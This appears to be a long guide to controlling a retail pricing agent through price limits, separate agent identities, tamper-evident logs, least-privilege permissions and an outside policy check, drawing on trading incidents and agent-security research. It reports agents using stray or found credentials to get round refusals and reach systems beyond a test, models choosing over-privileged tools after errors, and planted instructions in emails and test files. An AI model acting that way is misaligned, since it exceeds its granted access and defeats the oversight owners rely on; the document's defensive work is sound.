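Suppose a fault sets the price of 2,000 items to $20 each when they cost the retailer $40, and each item sells three units an hour. The retailer loses 2,000 × 3 × $20, or $120,000, in an hour. With a floor at 95% of cost, the lowest possible price is $38, so the retailer loses $2 a unit, or $12,000 an hour. But if the fault pushed all 20,000 items down to their floors, the loss would again be $120,000 an hour. The limit of 200 items below cost would reduce that loss to $1,200.

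Detection time matters just as much. If nobody notices the original fault until the next day's review, the total reaches $2.88 million after 24 hours at $120,000 an hour.

An estimate of the loss from a mistakenly low price should use the sales rate expected at that price, capped by the available stock. The ordinary sales rate would make the estimate too low, because bargains attract buyers. The estimate should also include the hours until the correct prices are restored, since sales continue after someone notices the error.

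The formula can also help set a limit. Suppose the retailer could accept a loss of $10,000, would need two hours to restore its prices, and expects sales of each item priced below cost to quadruple to 12 units an hour. At a loss of $2 per unit, each of these items could lose the retailer $48 in two hours. Dividing $10,000 by $48 gives 208 items, so the table sets the automatic limit at 200.

### The one-penny prices of 2014

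RepricerExpress, a pricing tool for online sellers, sent wrong prices to Amazon for about an hour on the evening of 12 December 2014. Some items dropped to a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that Go2Games, a video game retailer, shipped goods worth £10,990.78 that customers had bought for £146.59. Some sellers lost up to $30,000, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014).

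RepricerExpress's tool let sellers set minimum and maximum prices, and the company advertised a speed of 60,000 listings an hour, as The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* reports. The minimum should have prevented penny prices, but the software somehow failed to apply it, according to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*. Fortune attributes the penny prices to a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts, while Channel 4 News reported three days later that the cause was still unclear. A working minimum would have stopped such a loop. The company had put the limit in the same tool that set the prices, so a single fault could both produce a wrong price and disable the limit.

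In a statement published by ChannelX (2014), the chief executive of RepricerExpress advised sellers to keep Amazon's own pricing alerts switched on. Those alerts ran on Amazon's system, so they could still work when the pricing tool failed. He also said that RepricerExpress was sending correct prices within about an hour of the first report, but took a few more hours to restore the old prices where it could.

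Amazon cancelled most of the orders. Practical Ecommerce thought that sellers who used Amazon's warehouses suffered most, because Amazon could ship their goods before they saw the orders. Sellers who shipped their own orders the next morning could therefore reverse the same price error more easily.

### What an optimiser does at a limit

Even when a limit works, an optimiser tends to settle at it if going past it would improve its objective. At the $64.80 ceiling, the kettle sells 72 units a day at a profit of $24.80 each, or about $1,786 in total. At $54, the daily profit is only $1,400. An agent that maximises daily profit will therefore make the ceiling its normal price, so the owner should set the ceiling at a price they would be happy to charge every day.

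If the agent prices many items at their limits, its objective probably conflicts with the mandate. Changing the ceiling would only shift those prices with it. The retailer would do better to include the cost of losing regular customers in the agent's objective.

A company can apply limits by clipping or by constrained optimisation. Clipping lets the agent choose any value, then replaces a value outside the limits with the nearest permitted one. With constrained optimisation, the agent searches only among permitted values. The two methods often give the same result for a single price, but they can differ when one decision depends on another.

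Suppose the agent has 300 units to divide among three warehouses, and each must hold at least 50. If it ignores the minimum, it might assign 180, 120 and 0. Clipping then raises the zero to 50, which brings the total to 350, 50 more than the agent has. A constrained optimiser accounts for the total and the minimum together. It takes the 50 units from where losing them does the least harm, and might assign 150, 100 and 50.

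Clipping can also mislead an agent that learns from its results. Suppose the agent proposes $90 for the kettle, and a clipping program changes this to $64.80. If nobody tells the agent, it will record a profit of $1,786 as the result of charging $90. At $90, the seller might sell only 20 kettles and make a profit of $1,000. If someone later removed the ceiling, the agent could start charging $90 because its records showed that this price worked well. The system must therefore report the price that took effect to the agent.

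Constrained optimisation still needs an outside check, because the optimiser itself may be faulty. That check should usually refuse a bad value instead of clipping it. If the agent proposes $5.25 for the kettle, clipping turns an obvious error into a plausible price of $38, and the retailer loses $2 on every sale. Refusing the change keeps the price at $54 and can alert staff to the fault.

### What trading firms had to learn

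Financial regulators have required limits like these for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the rule's requirements. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block apparent duplicate orders and orders that exceed set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period. The controls must also block orders that would take the firm or any customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

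The EU's RTS 6, which has applied to algorithmic trading firms since 2018, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must also switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when the American rule was already in force. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function, unused since 2003, was still on the servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function.

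In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated the old function. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with that flag set, it kept sending smaller orders without checking whether it had already filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, the server made four million trades in 154 stocks.

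The router followed fixed instructions and did not learn or choose goals, so a company can't assume that a simple rule-based pricing tool is safe to run without limits.

Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but that limit did not apply to these 212 orders and could not have restricted their number anyway. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. But no program connected that limit to the router, which kept sending orders while Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, tied to the account limit could have stopped the router far earlier.

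Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed its positions but not its limits. The screen gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

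### Harms that nobody foresaw

Limits aimed at a particular cause can guard only against harms that people have imagined. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. It responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding a check of the test data to a list. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Ten months later, Knight lost about 60 times as much because of a different fault.

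A limit on a quantity, by contrast, works regardless of the cause. Nobody at Knight foresaw that an old function would start running on one server, but a cap on total positions, connected to the router, would have limited the loss. The retailer's floor likewise blocks a $5.25 price for a kettle, whether it comes from a typing mistake, a forged email or a faulty model.

The mandate can also forbid everything it does not explicitly allow. The retailer then has to foresee only what the agent should do, such as changing prices and moving stock, rather than every way it might misuse a database. IMDA suggests a similar default for new actions that no approval policy covers. This restriction will sometimes prevent the agent from making a useful change, so the mandate should name someone who can grant exceptions that expire.

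The objection is stronger for harms that don't show up in any quantity the mandate limits. The retailer's agent could keep stock low in poorer districts for months while every warehouse stayed above its minimum. No single transfer would break a limit, and daily profit might look healthy. Someone has to review the overall results periodically to check whether they still serve the mandate's purpose.

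Evidence also suggests that people write poor rules. In the experiment on user-written policies, 16 of the 94 participants in an early sample set their own permission rules in advance. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved actions one at a time. The group was small, and its members were not pricing specialists writing limits for a single task. Still, the retailer should test the limits it writes on deliberately bad changes before relying on them.

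## Giving the agent its own identity

Some wrong prices will fall within the mandate's limits, and someone will have to find out which program set them and stop it. How hard this is depends on the identity the agent used.

Suppose Sam Reid, who buys kitchenware for the retailer, asks the agent on Monday to match rivals' prices on his items until Friday. The agent mistakes a rival's smaller kettle for the model the retailer sells and cuts the price from $54.00 to $48.60. The cut is exactly 10%, so the mandate allows it without approval. At the usual 100 sales a day, the mistake costs the retailer $540 a day in profit.

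### Four ways for an agent to sign in

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What staff must switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "commerce-service changed the price" | An account that the refund program also uses |
| A person's own login | "Sam Reid changed the price" | Reid's login, which he needs for his own work |
| Acting on behalf of a named person | "pricing-agent changed the price for Sam Reid" | The agent's authority to act for Reid |
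| Separate agent identity | "pricing-agent changed the price" | The agent's identity |

When several programs share a service account, the log shows only that one of them made a change. Staff then have to compare the time of the change with each program's own records, if it keeps any. If they can't wait, they must disable the whole account, and customers stop getting refunds. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent in this position. It places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and auditors don't notice for two weeks. The investigators have only chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which fully shows what happened.

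Letting the agent use a person's login is worse, because the log is then wrong instead of vague. It names Reid, who did not choose $48.60 and may not know about it. The agent can also do everything Reid can, just as Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions. NIST reports that people have quickly got into the habit of sharing their own credentials with agents, and warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction. Reid could also blame the agent for a price he set himself.

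When an agent acts on behalf of a named person, the log records both names. This works for Reid's request, but not for the overnight price changes, which nobody in particular asked for. Putting a manager's name on them would suggest that the manager had a say in each one. The log should list those changes under the agent's name alone, and the company's records should show who owns the agent. The agent therefore needs its own identity, and the retailer should add a person's name whenever someone asks for a change.

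Few companies seem to have done this. SailPoint, which sells identity controls for agents, found that 79% of enterprises run agents in production but only 2% have identity controls designed for them, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026). The 2% probably reflects a strict definition, because the same research found that 24% of enterprises "govern agentic security".

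### Setting up the identity

The retailer registers the agent before issuing it any credential. The entry gives the agent a unique name and states its purpose, the software and model it runs on, the version of the mandate that applies, and the date when the registration lapses unless someone renews it. It also names an owner, whom Bradshaw calls a sponsor. Here the owner is Dana Ortiz, the commercial manager, who answers for the agent's prices and can order it to stop. The owner needs to be a named person rather than a department, because staff who find a wrong price at night need to know whom to ring.

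Next, the agent has to prove that it is the registered program. A password in a file can't prove this, because any program that reads the file can use the password, as happened at PocketOS. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard for identifying running software, allows a small trusted service on each machine to use the operating system to identify the program calling it. The service can compare the program's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's file, with the one in its records. If they match, the service issues a certificate that soon expires, so the agent never has to store a permanent secret.

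This check identifies the program but doesn't examine its inputs, so a language-model agent that has just accepted a forged email still has the right fingerprint. The method also works best on servers that the company controls. NIST warns that when staff run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, the company struggles to keep a central record of those agents.

The agent then exchanges its certificate for a token that the price database will accept. If each token lasts ten minutes, the agent needs 144 a day and makes about 556 price changes with each. A thief who copied a token would have at most ten minutes to use it, although a fast program could do a lot of damage in that time. The token can name the price database as the only system that should accept it, so the warehouse system will reject it. The access system can also use a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession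 to tie the token to a private key that stays with the agent, so that a thief would need the key as well.

Reid's request calls for a token that names two parties. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your account, has an extension for this called token exchange:

1. Reid signs in to the pricing dashboard and asks the agent to match rivals' prices. The dashboard gives the agent a token that stands for Reid.
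2. The agent sends the access system Reid's token together with its own, and asks for a new one to use with the price database.
3. The access system checks that Reid may change kitchenware prices and that the agent may act for him.
4. It issues a token that names Reid as the person represented and the agent as the party acting. The database copies both names into its log.

The same standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Reid. The log then looks the same as if the agent had used his login, so the retailer should configure the access system to refuse impersonation requests.

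Token exchange also gives some protection against the confused deputy problem. If a marketing intern asks the agent to cut the price of a kettle, the token names the intern, who has no permission to change prices, and the access system or the database can refuse. The standard leaves it to the company to decide whose permissions count, and the sensible choice is to allow only what both the person and the agent may do. Token exchange does not protect against instructions in a supplier's email, because the supplier never signs in. If the agent acts on the email during an overnight run, it uses its own authority and the log names only the agent.

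### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose the retailer's agent starts a sub-agent to reprice 60 kettles within the next hour. It should request a new token from the access system that names the sub-agent, covers only those 60 items and expires after an hour, rather than lend the sub-agent its own token, which covers all of Reid's kitchenware. NHI Management Group's *AIMS and agent identity* says such a handover has to preserve who authorised it, what it allows and when it ends.

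Existing standards work well for a single handover but poorly when there are several in a row. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a commentary on guidance from the US National Security Agency, explains that when one agent calls a second and the second calls a service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential, with no record of what the original person asked for or ruled out. OAuth's token exchange can list the earlier agents inside the token, but the standard treats that list as information only, so it isn't used to decide whether to allow a change. The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, so the access system has to enforce that when it issues the token. NIST points to transaction tokens, an emerging specification that would carry the original authority along the whole chain and help ensure that it shrinks at each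 step. Until such tools mature, the retailer could forbid its sub-agents to start other agents.

### Retiring the identity

An agent's identity can remain after a company shuts the agent down. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists these orphaned identities among the risks in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, along with dormant credentials that somebody can exploit. The article also recounts how, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used them to get into systems outside the test.

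To retire its agent, the retailer must cancel the agent's credentials, its authority to act for Reid and others, and any sub-agents' tokens. It must do this in every system where the agent has an identity. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across systems, can automate much of this work. The retailer should keep the register entry so that staff can still interpret old logs, and should never reuse the agent's name for another program.

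An organisation should retire an agent's identity when it replaces the agent with a different kind of program, such as a language model in place of an optimiser. Kantara warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its authorisation stays the same.

A small marketplace seller can't do all of this, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) notes that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. But even a small seller can usually give its pricing tool a login that nothing else uses, write down who is responsible for it, and delete the login when it stops using the tool.

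### A complete record of one price change

When something goes wrong, a company needs to establish which agent acted, what permission it had and what happened, as Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) puts it. For the kettle, a record that answers all three might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 46,953 of 9 November 2026, stored at 14:05:09 UTC |
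| Change | item 1182 (kettle), price, $54.00 to $48.60 |
| Acting party | pricing-agent-01; owner Dana Ortiz |
| On behalf of | Sam Reid, kitchenware buyer; request 771, ends 13 November, 18:00 UTC |
| Chain of agents | pricing-agent-01 only, no sub-agent |
| Program | version 3.2; fingerprint matched the register at 14:00:00 UTC |
| Token | number 85; valid 14:00:00 to 14:10:00 UTC; kitchenware prices only |
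| Policy check | allowed under mandate version 7; single change 10% (limit 10%); 24-hour change 10% (limit 15%); floor $38.00; ceiling $64.80 |
| Human approval | not required |
| Data used | rival's price $48.60 for its model K-200, read at 13:50 UTC; recorded cost $40.00 |
| Agent's stated reason | "Match the lowest price for the same kettle" |
| Outcome | new price saved in the price database at 14:05:08 UTC |
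| Seal | fingerprint of record 46,952 |

Staff can spot the mistake from the line on the data used, because looking up the K-200 shows that it is a smaller kettle. They can then search for other changes based on bad matches. They can also use the line naming Reid to find the request to cancel and the one naming Ortiz to see whom to call.

The agent should not write this record itself. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga advises companies to rely on the log of the system that received the change, keep that log out of the agent's reach, and treat the agent's own account as a claim. So the retailer's price database records the change and the names in the token, and the policy check adds its result. The agent supplies only the stated reason. The retailer should also save a copy of the rival's price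 as it arrived, so that staff don't have to trust the agent's version.

The seal makes tampering visible because each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody alters record 46,952, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in record 46,953. An intruder could recompute every later seal, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. Storage is not an obstacle, since 80,000 records a day at about a kilobyte each come to roughly 29 gigabytes a year.

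### What auditors found at a consumer lender

Many companies' logs lack the information needed to answer these questions. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a group of language-model agents that they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents shortened the process from several days to less than a day in about four out of five cases.

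The lender's access system had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran on live service accounts with far more permission than any single task required. Reviewers later found permissions that no job role justified, because the system assumed that every user was an employee with defined duties. Guda and colleagues point out that this was an audit failure whether or not anyone had misused the access.

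Attribution also failed because one agent fetched documents, a second reasoned about them and a third combined the results, which made it unclear which agent had made a given decision. The system logged the agents' use of tools, but nobody could trace the log entries to applicants' cases. US lending law requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning someone down, and none of the agent frameworks in the deployment produced a good enough record for that without extra software. To make decisions traceable, the team had to use the messages between agents as its main evidence, rather than the individual calls to each model.

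Internal auditors and people watching the live system found the most serious faults, which security testing had missed. In one case unrelated to access, an outdated policy left in the document store made the agents demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The retailer's record includes the version of the mandate so that staff can catch this kind of error.

The study covers a single deployment, described by its builders, and does not report how many accounts had excessive permissions, so it can't show how common these faults are. But the cause it identifies, an access system designed around employees' jobs, is ordinary enough that a retailer should expect to have it too. Attribution is a milder problem for pricing agents, because a price change is one entry in one database, while a credit decision draws on many documents.

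### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The change does not limit the tenets to unusually capable systems.

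The tenets grew out of the February concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. It should also leave a tamper-evident record of its actions that it can't alter.

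NIST intends companies to combine the tenets and apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data and tools it can reach. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, a separate policy, and access decisions made by fixed rules. A company that adopted only delegation would still be exposed to the supplier's email.

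The retailer could follow much of this today with established tools, but NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its work on digital identity, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such a project begins, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Long chains of agents are one weak point, as NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* also argues. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* lists a proposed internet standard for authenticating and authorising agents as work in progress. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with worked examples. A company that sets up an agent before then should make sure it can replace its token system later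 without rebuilding the agent.

### Harm within the agent's permissions

A commenter on NIST's August post objected that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The kettle's price is an example of this. It was wrong even though the agent was properly registered, its program was genuine, its token was valid and Reid had asked for the price match.

Suppose the agent made the same mistake on 2,000 kitchenware items, cutting each price by $5.40, and each item sold three units an hour. The retailer would lose $32,400 an hour in profit. No item would be priced below cost and no cut would exceed 10%, so the mandate's limits would not stop the changes. A name in the log would not make the agent more careful either. People take more care when they know they will have to answer for a mistake, but with an agent that pressure falls on its owner, who acts only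 before or after the change.

A separate identity helps only after somebody notices the problem. If that takes three hours, the retailer has already lost $97,200. If the agent has its own identity, staff can then revoke its access without stopping refunds and use the records to list the prices they need to restore. With a shared account, they might spend two more hours working out which program was responsible, which would cost the retailer another $64,800.

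The objection is weaker because limits on an agent depend on identifying it, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two. The retailer wants its agent to need approval for any price cut above 10%, but Ortiz must be free to clear a discontinued kettle at half price. If both write to the database through the same account, the policy check can't tell their changes apart. It must then either apply the agent's 10% limit to Ortiz or let the agent make the same large cuts she can, without approval.

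## Restricting what the agent's credentials allow

The retailer's agent now has its own identity, so the retailer can give it permissions that no other program or person shares. Under least privilege, an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The agent's task is to set prices and move stock. Assigning it an existing role, such as "pricing editor", would be quickest, but the retailer created that role for its staff, so it would also let the agent change recorded costs, upload whole price lists and delete old ones.

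Overly broad permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft (2026) warns that a badly set permission may do more damage when an agent holds it than when an ordinary service account does, because one agent can work across several systems in a single task.

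### Narrowing the role step by step

The retailer can cut the role down in five steps. Each step keeps the restrictions above it.

| Narrowed by | What the agent may still do | Worst remaining mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything a pricing editor can | Delete price lists in every system |
| System | Use the price database only | Delete the online store's price list |
| Item | Touch only the 20,000 items it manages | Delete those items or rewrite their costs |
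| Operation | Update the price field only | Price the $54 kettle at zero |
| Value | Move the kettle's price between $48.60 and $59.40 in one step without approval | Set a wrong price inside that range |
| Time | Do so only while its token is valid | The same, until the token expires |

Stock transfers need a second permission, narrowed in the same way.

Ordinary access systems can usually handle the first three steps, because databases commonly grant permissions by table, row or column. But these systems rarely restrict amounts, so the retailer needs a policy check, a fixed program outside the agent that allows or refuses each proposed change.

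The last step, withdrawing permissions that are no longer needed, is easy to neglect. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping to least privilege over time. Suppose Sam Reid's request to match rivals' prices ends on Friday, but nobody withdraws the permission that came with it. Every later change under that permission will pass the check, although the agent no longer needs the permission.

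The retailer should also limit what the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the data a tool returns as a separate level at which to apply least privilege. For example, a tool that looks up past sales can return quantities and dates without customers' names.

### The policy check in pseudocode

The check turns the mandate's limits into a short program. For price changes it might look like this, where the first line that applies settles the result:

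```
CHECK A PRICE CHANGE (agent, item, new price)

  REFUSE if the token does not cover this agent, this item
         and the operation "update price"
  REFUSE if any figure needed below is missing

  change     = % difference from the current price
  day change = largest % difference from any price charged
               in the last 24 hours
  below cost = number of items that would be priced below cost

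  REFUSE if new price < 95% of recorded cost
  REFUSE if new price > 120% of regular price
  REFUSE if the data on rivals' prices are over 12 hours old

  ALLOW  if change <= 10% and day change <= 15%
         and below cost <= 200
  ASK THE OWNER if change <= 25% and day change <= 30%
         and below cost <= 1,000
  REFUSE everything else
```

The check itself looks up the current price, the cost and the regular price, so a mistaken or deceived agent can't supply false figures. The final line blocks any action the retailer did not foresee.

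Suppose the agent proposes three prices for the kettle, which cost $40 and has sold at $54 for the past day. The data are an hour old, and few items are priced below cost.

| Proposed price | Reason for the proposal | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52.50 | A rival cut its price | A 2.8% cut, within every automatic limit | Allowed |
| $41.00 | A supplier's email mentions a promotion | A 24.1% cut, over 10% but under 25% | Sent to Dana Ortiz, the agent's owner |
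| $5.25 | A misplaced decimal point | Below the $38 floor | Refused |

The check limits what a deceived agent can do, but it does not detect that the email is a trick. It stops the $41 price only because the cut is large, and Ortiz can then find out that there is no promotion. If the supplier had asked for $49, a cut of 9.3%, the check would have allowed it.

An approval can also go out of date before the change takes effect. Suppose Ortiz approves $41 anyway, but the kettle's recorded cost rises to $44 before the database saves the new price. The floor is now $41.80, so the mandate forbids the price she approved. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes the same problem with a share order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. In his design, every change to the agent's authority gets a new version number,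 and the last checkpoint before the market rejects any order approved under an old one. He has tested this only with a simulated broker. The retailer can get much of the benefit by running the whole check again just before the database saves the price, and counting Ortiz's approval only for the limits she is allowed to relax.

### Where the check has to sit

The check should sit between the agent and the database, and the database should accept the agent's changes only through that check. Otherwise, the agent could bypass the check by writing to the database directly. An agent may look for another route after a refusal, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a stray token.

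A company can't assume that its agent software checks each tool call before running it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they limited which tools an agent could see but by default did not authorise each call. An agent with a "set price" tool could therefore call it with any price. A monitor that only records calls would not prevent this, because the price would already be live when somebody read the record.

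An instruction in the prompt also doesn't limit what the agent is able to do, even if it is as plain as "never price below cost". PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, and a supplier's email can contain instructions that contradict the retailer's. The agent can still set a $5.25 price if the database would accept it.

### How often models choose more power than they need

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report that 6 of 11 models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. The figure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which gave each model a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had modest permissions and three had much broader ones. In one scenario, the model had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, or write directly to the employee database and skip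 the usual validation.

The weaker tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the model had five turns to finish. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Most of this behaviour was a reaction to the errors. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. When every tool worked the first time, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios. With the errors restored, they used one too early in 57% and 63%. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent's ordinary choices, but it is relevant when tools fail, such as when a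 database times out at night.

In another respect, the figure is too low because it leaves out cases where a model tried each weaker tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying a weaker tool would have worked. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 escalated too early in 18% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87%.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether better information would help. They told the models to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error, and labelled each tool's privilege on a scale from 1 to 10. With both measures, early escalation by the large model Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4% to 2.9%. The share of scenarios it completed using only the weaker tools rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios.

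When the labels gave each tool's typical response time instead of its privilege, early escalation by DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A company can't rely on a limit that changes when someone edits an unrelated description.

General safety training did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%. The retailer can use a model trained this way but still needs the check. It can also avoid the choice by not giving the agent a powerful tool. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

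### Five systems that enforce the limits

Researchers have built several systems that put such limits outside the model. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the retailer's pseudocode. Its rules cover the name of a tool and the values sent to it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes during the task. A separate logic program checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. If so, someone has to approve them; otherwise they take effect at once.

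*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule makes the system ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The retailer could write its approval threshold the same way. AgentSpec steps in only when a rule matches, so a forgotten rule lets an action go ahead unchecked, whereas in Progent a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate action. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for robots caught 71% of the hazards.

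*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permission bundles that services such as Gmail already offer. It calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan and asks the user for any that are missing. Language models given the same job found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases at best, which is a good reason to use a calculation instead. But MiniScope can't distinguish between two calls that need the same bundle. For example, it would treat setting a price to $52.50 the same as setting it to $5.25, because both would need "edit prices".

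*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may also be no single smallest set of permissions, a possibility that MiniScope does not discuss. The retailer's agent could learn rivals' prices by browsing the web or by reading the purchasing team's mailbox. Neither permission includes the other, so a person has to decide which is the greater risk.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that gives each agent in a team different permissions. Before any agent reads a file that an attacker might have altered, CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the whole task. Each sub-agent then gets some of those permissions. In a software repair, for example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. If the test results contain a planted instruction to change a file, the agent that reads them doesn't have permission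 to change it.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) presents a compositional framework for companies that already have access rules for their staff. An agent can access an item only if a person with access has delegated it and the agent's current session covers the item. The framework adds these conditions to the existing rules without rewriting them. If Reid moves to another department and loses access to kitchenware prices, the agent can no longer change them for him.

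| System | Test | Result | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Two sets of simulated office, banking and other tasks with planted instructions | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none |
| AgentSpec | Risky code, robot hazards and traffic violations | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and all the hazards and violations tested | Headline results give only the delay, in milliseconds |
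| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real applications | Found the smallest permission set by calculation | Reported as 1% to 7% more delay and user confirmations for 18% to 60% of requests |
| CapScope | 300 repairs of small Python programs with planted instructions | Attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, against 47 of 75 with no limits | 68 of 75 repairs completed, against 72 |
| Compositional framework | Formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial rule sets | Existing human access stays intact | Not measured, as no agent performed tasks |

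These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests posed different dangers to different models, and none involved pricing. The CapScope experiment is the most useful for judging how many repairs are lost to restrictions, since it ran the same repairs under four sets of permissions. A fixed list of banned commands barely helped. Attacks succeeded in 46 of 75 runs, one fewer than with no limits, because the planted instructions called for ordinary-looking edits that the list didn't cover. Permissions tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced successful attacks to 33. Giving each agent only its own share of those permissions reduced them to 3, with no more repairs lost than under the shared permissions.

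The restrictions caused only some of CapScope's seven failed repairs. In two, the system had withheld a permission that the repair needed. In two more, an agent without editing rights found the correct fix, but the fix never reached the agent that could apply it. The other three repairs worked but ran out of time. Delay was the larger drawback, as the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept repeating requests that the system had refused.

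Zhou and Zhang (2026) show in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that every such system depends on something it can't guarantee, such as accurate rules or a correct description of what each tool does. The retailer has an advantage because its agent does the same narrow job every day, so people can write the rules once and check them carefully. On one of Progent's two tests, hand-written rules cut successful attacks to zero, but automatically drafted rules did not.

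### Permissions that are harmful only in combination

A check that examines one change at a time can miss harm that an agent causes by combining two permissions. Suppose the retailer lets its agent correct recorded costs as well as set prices. Either permission is reasonable alone. But an agent with both can lower the kettle's recorded cost from $40 to $30, which moves the price floor from $38 to $28.50, and then cut the price in steps that each pass the check.

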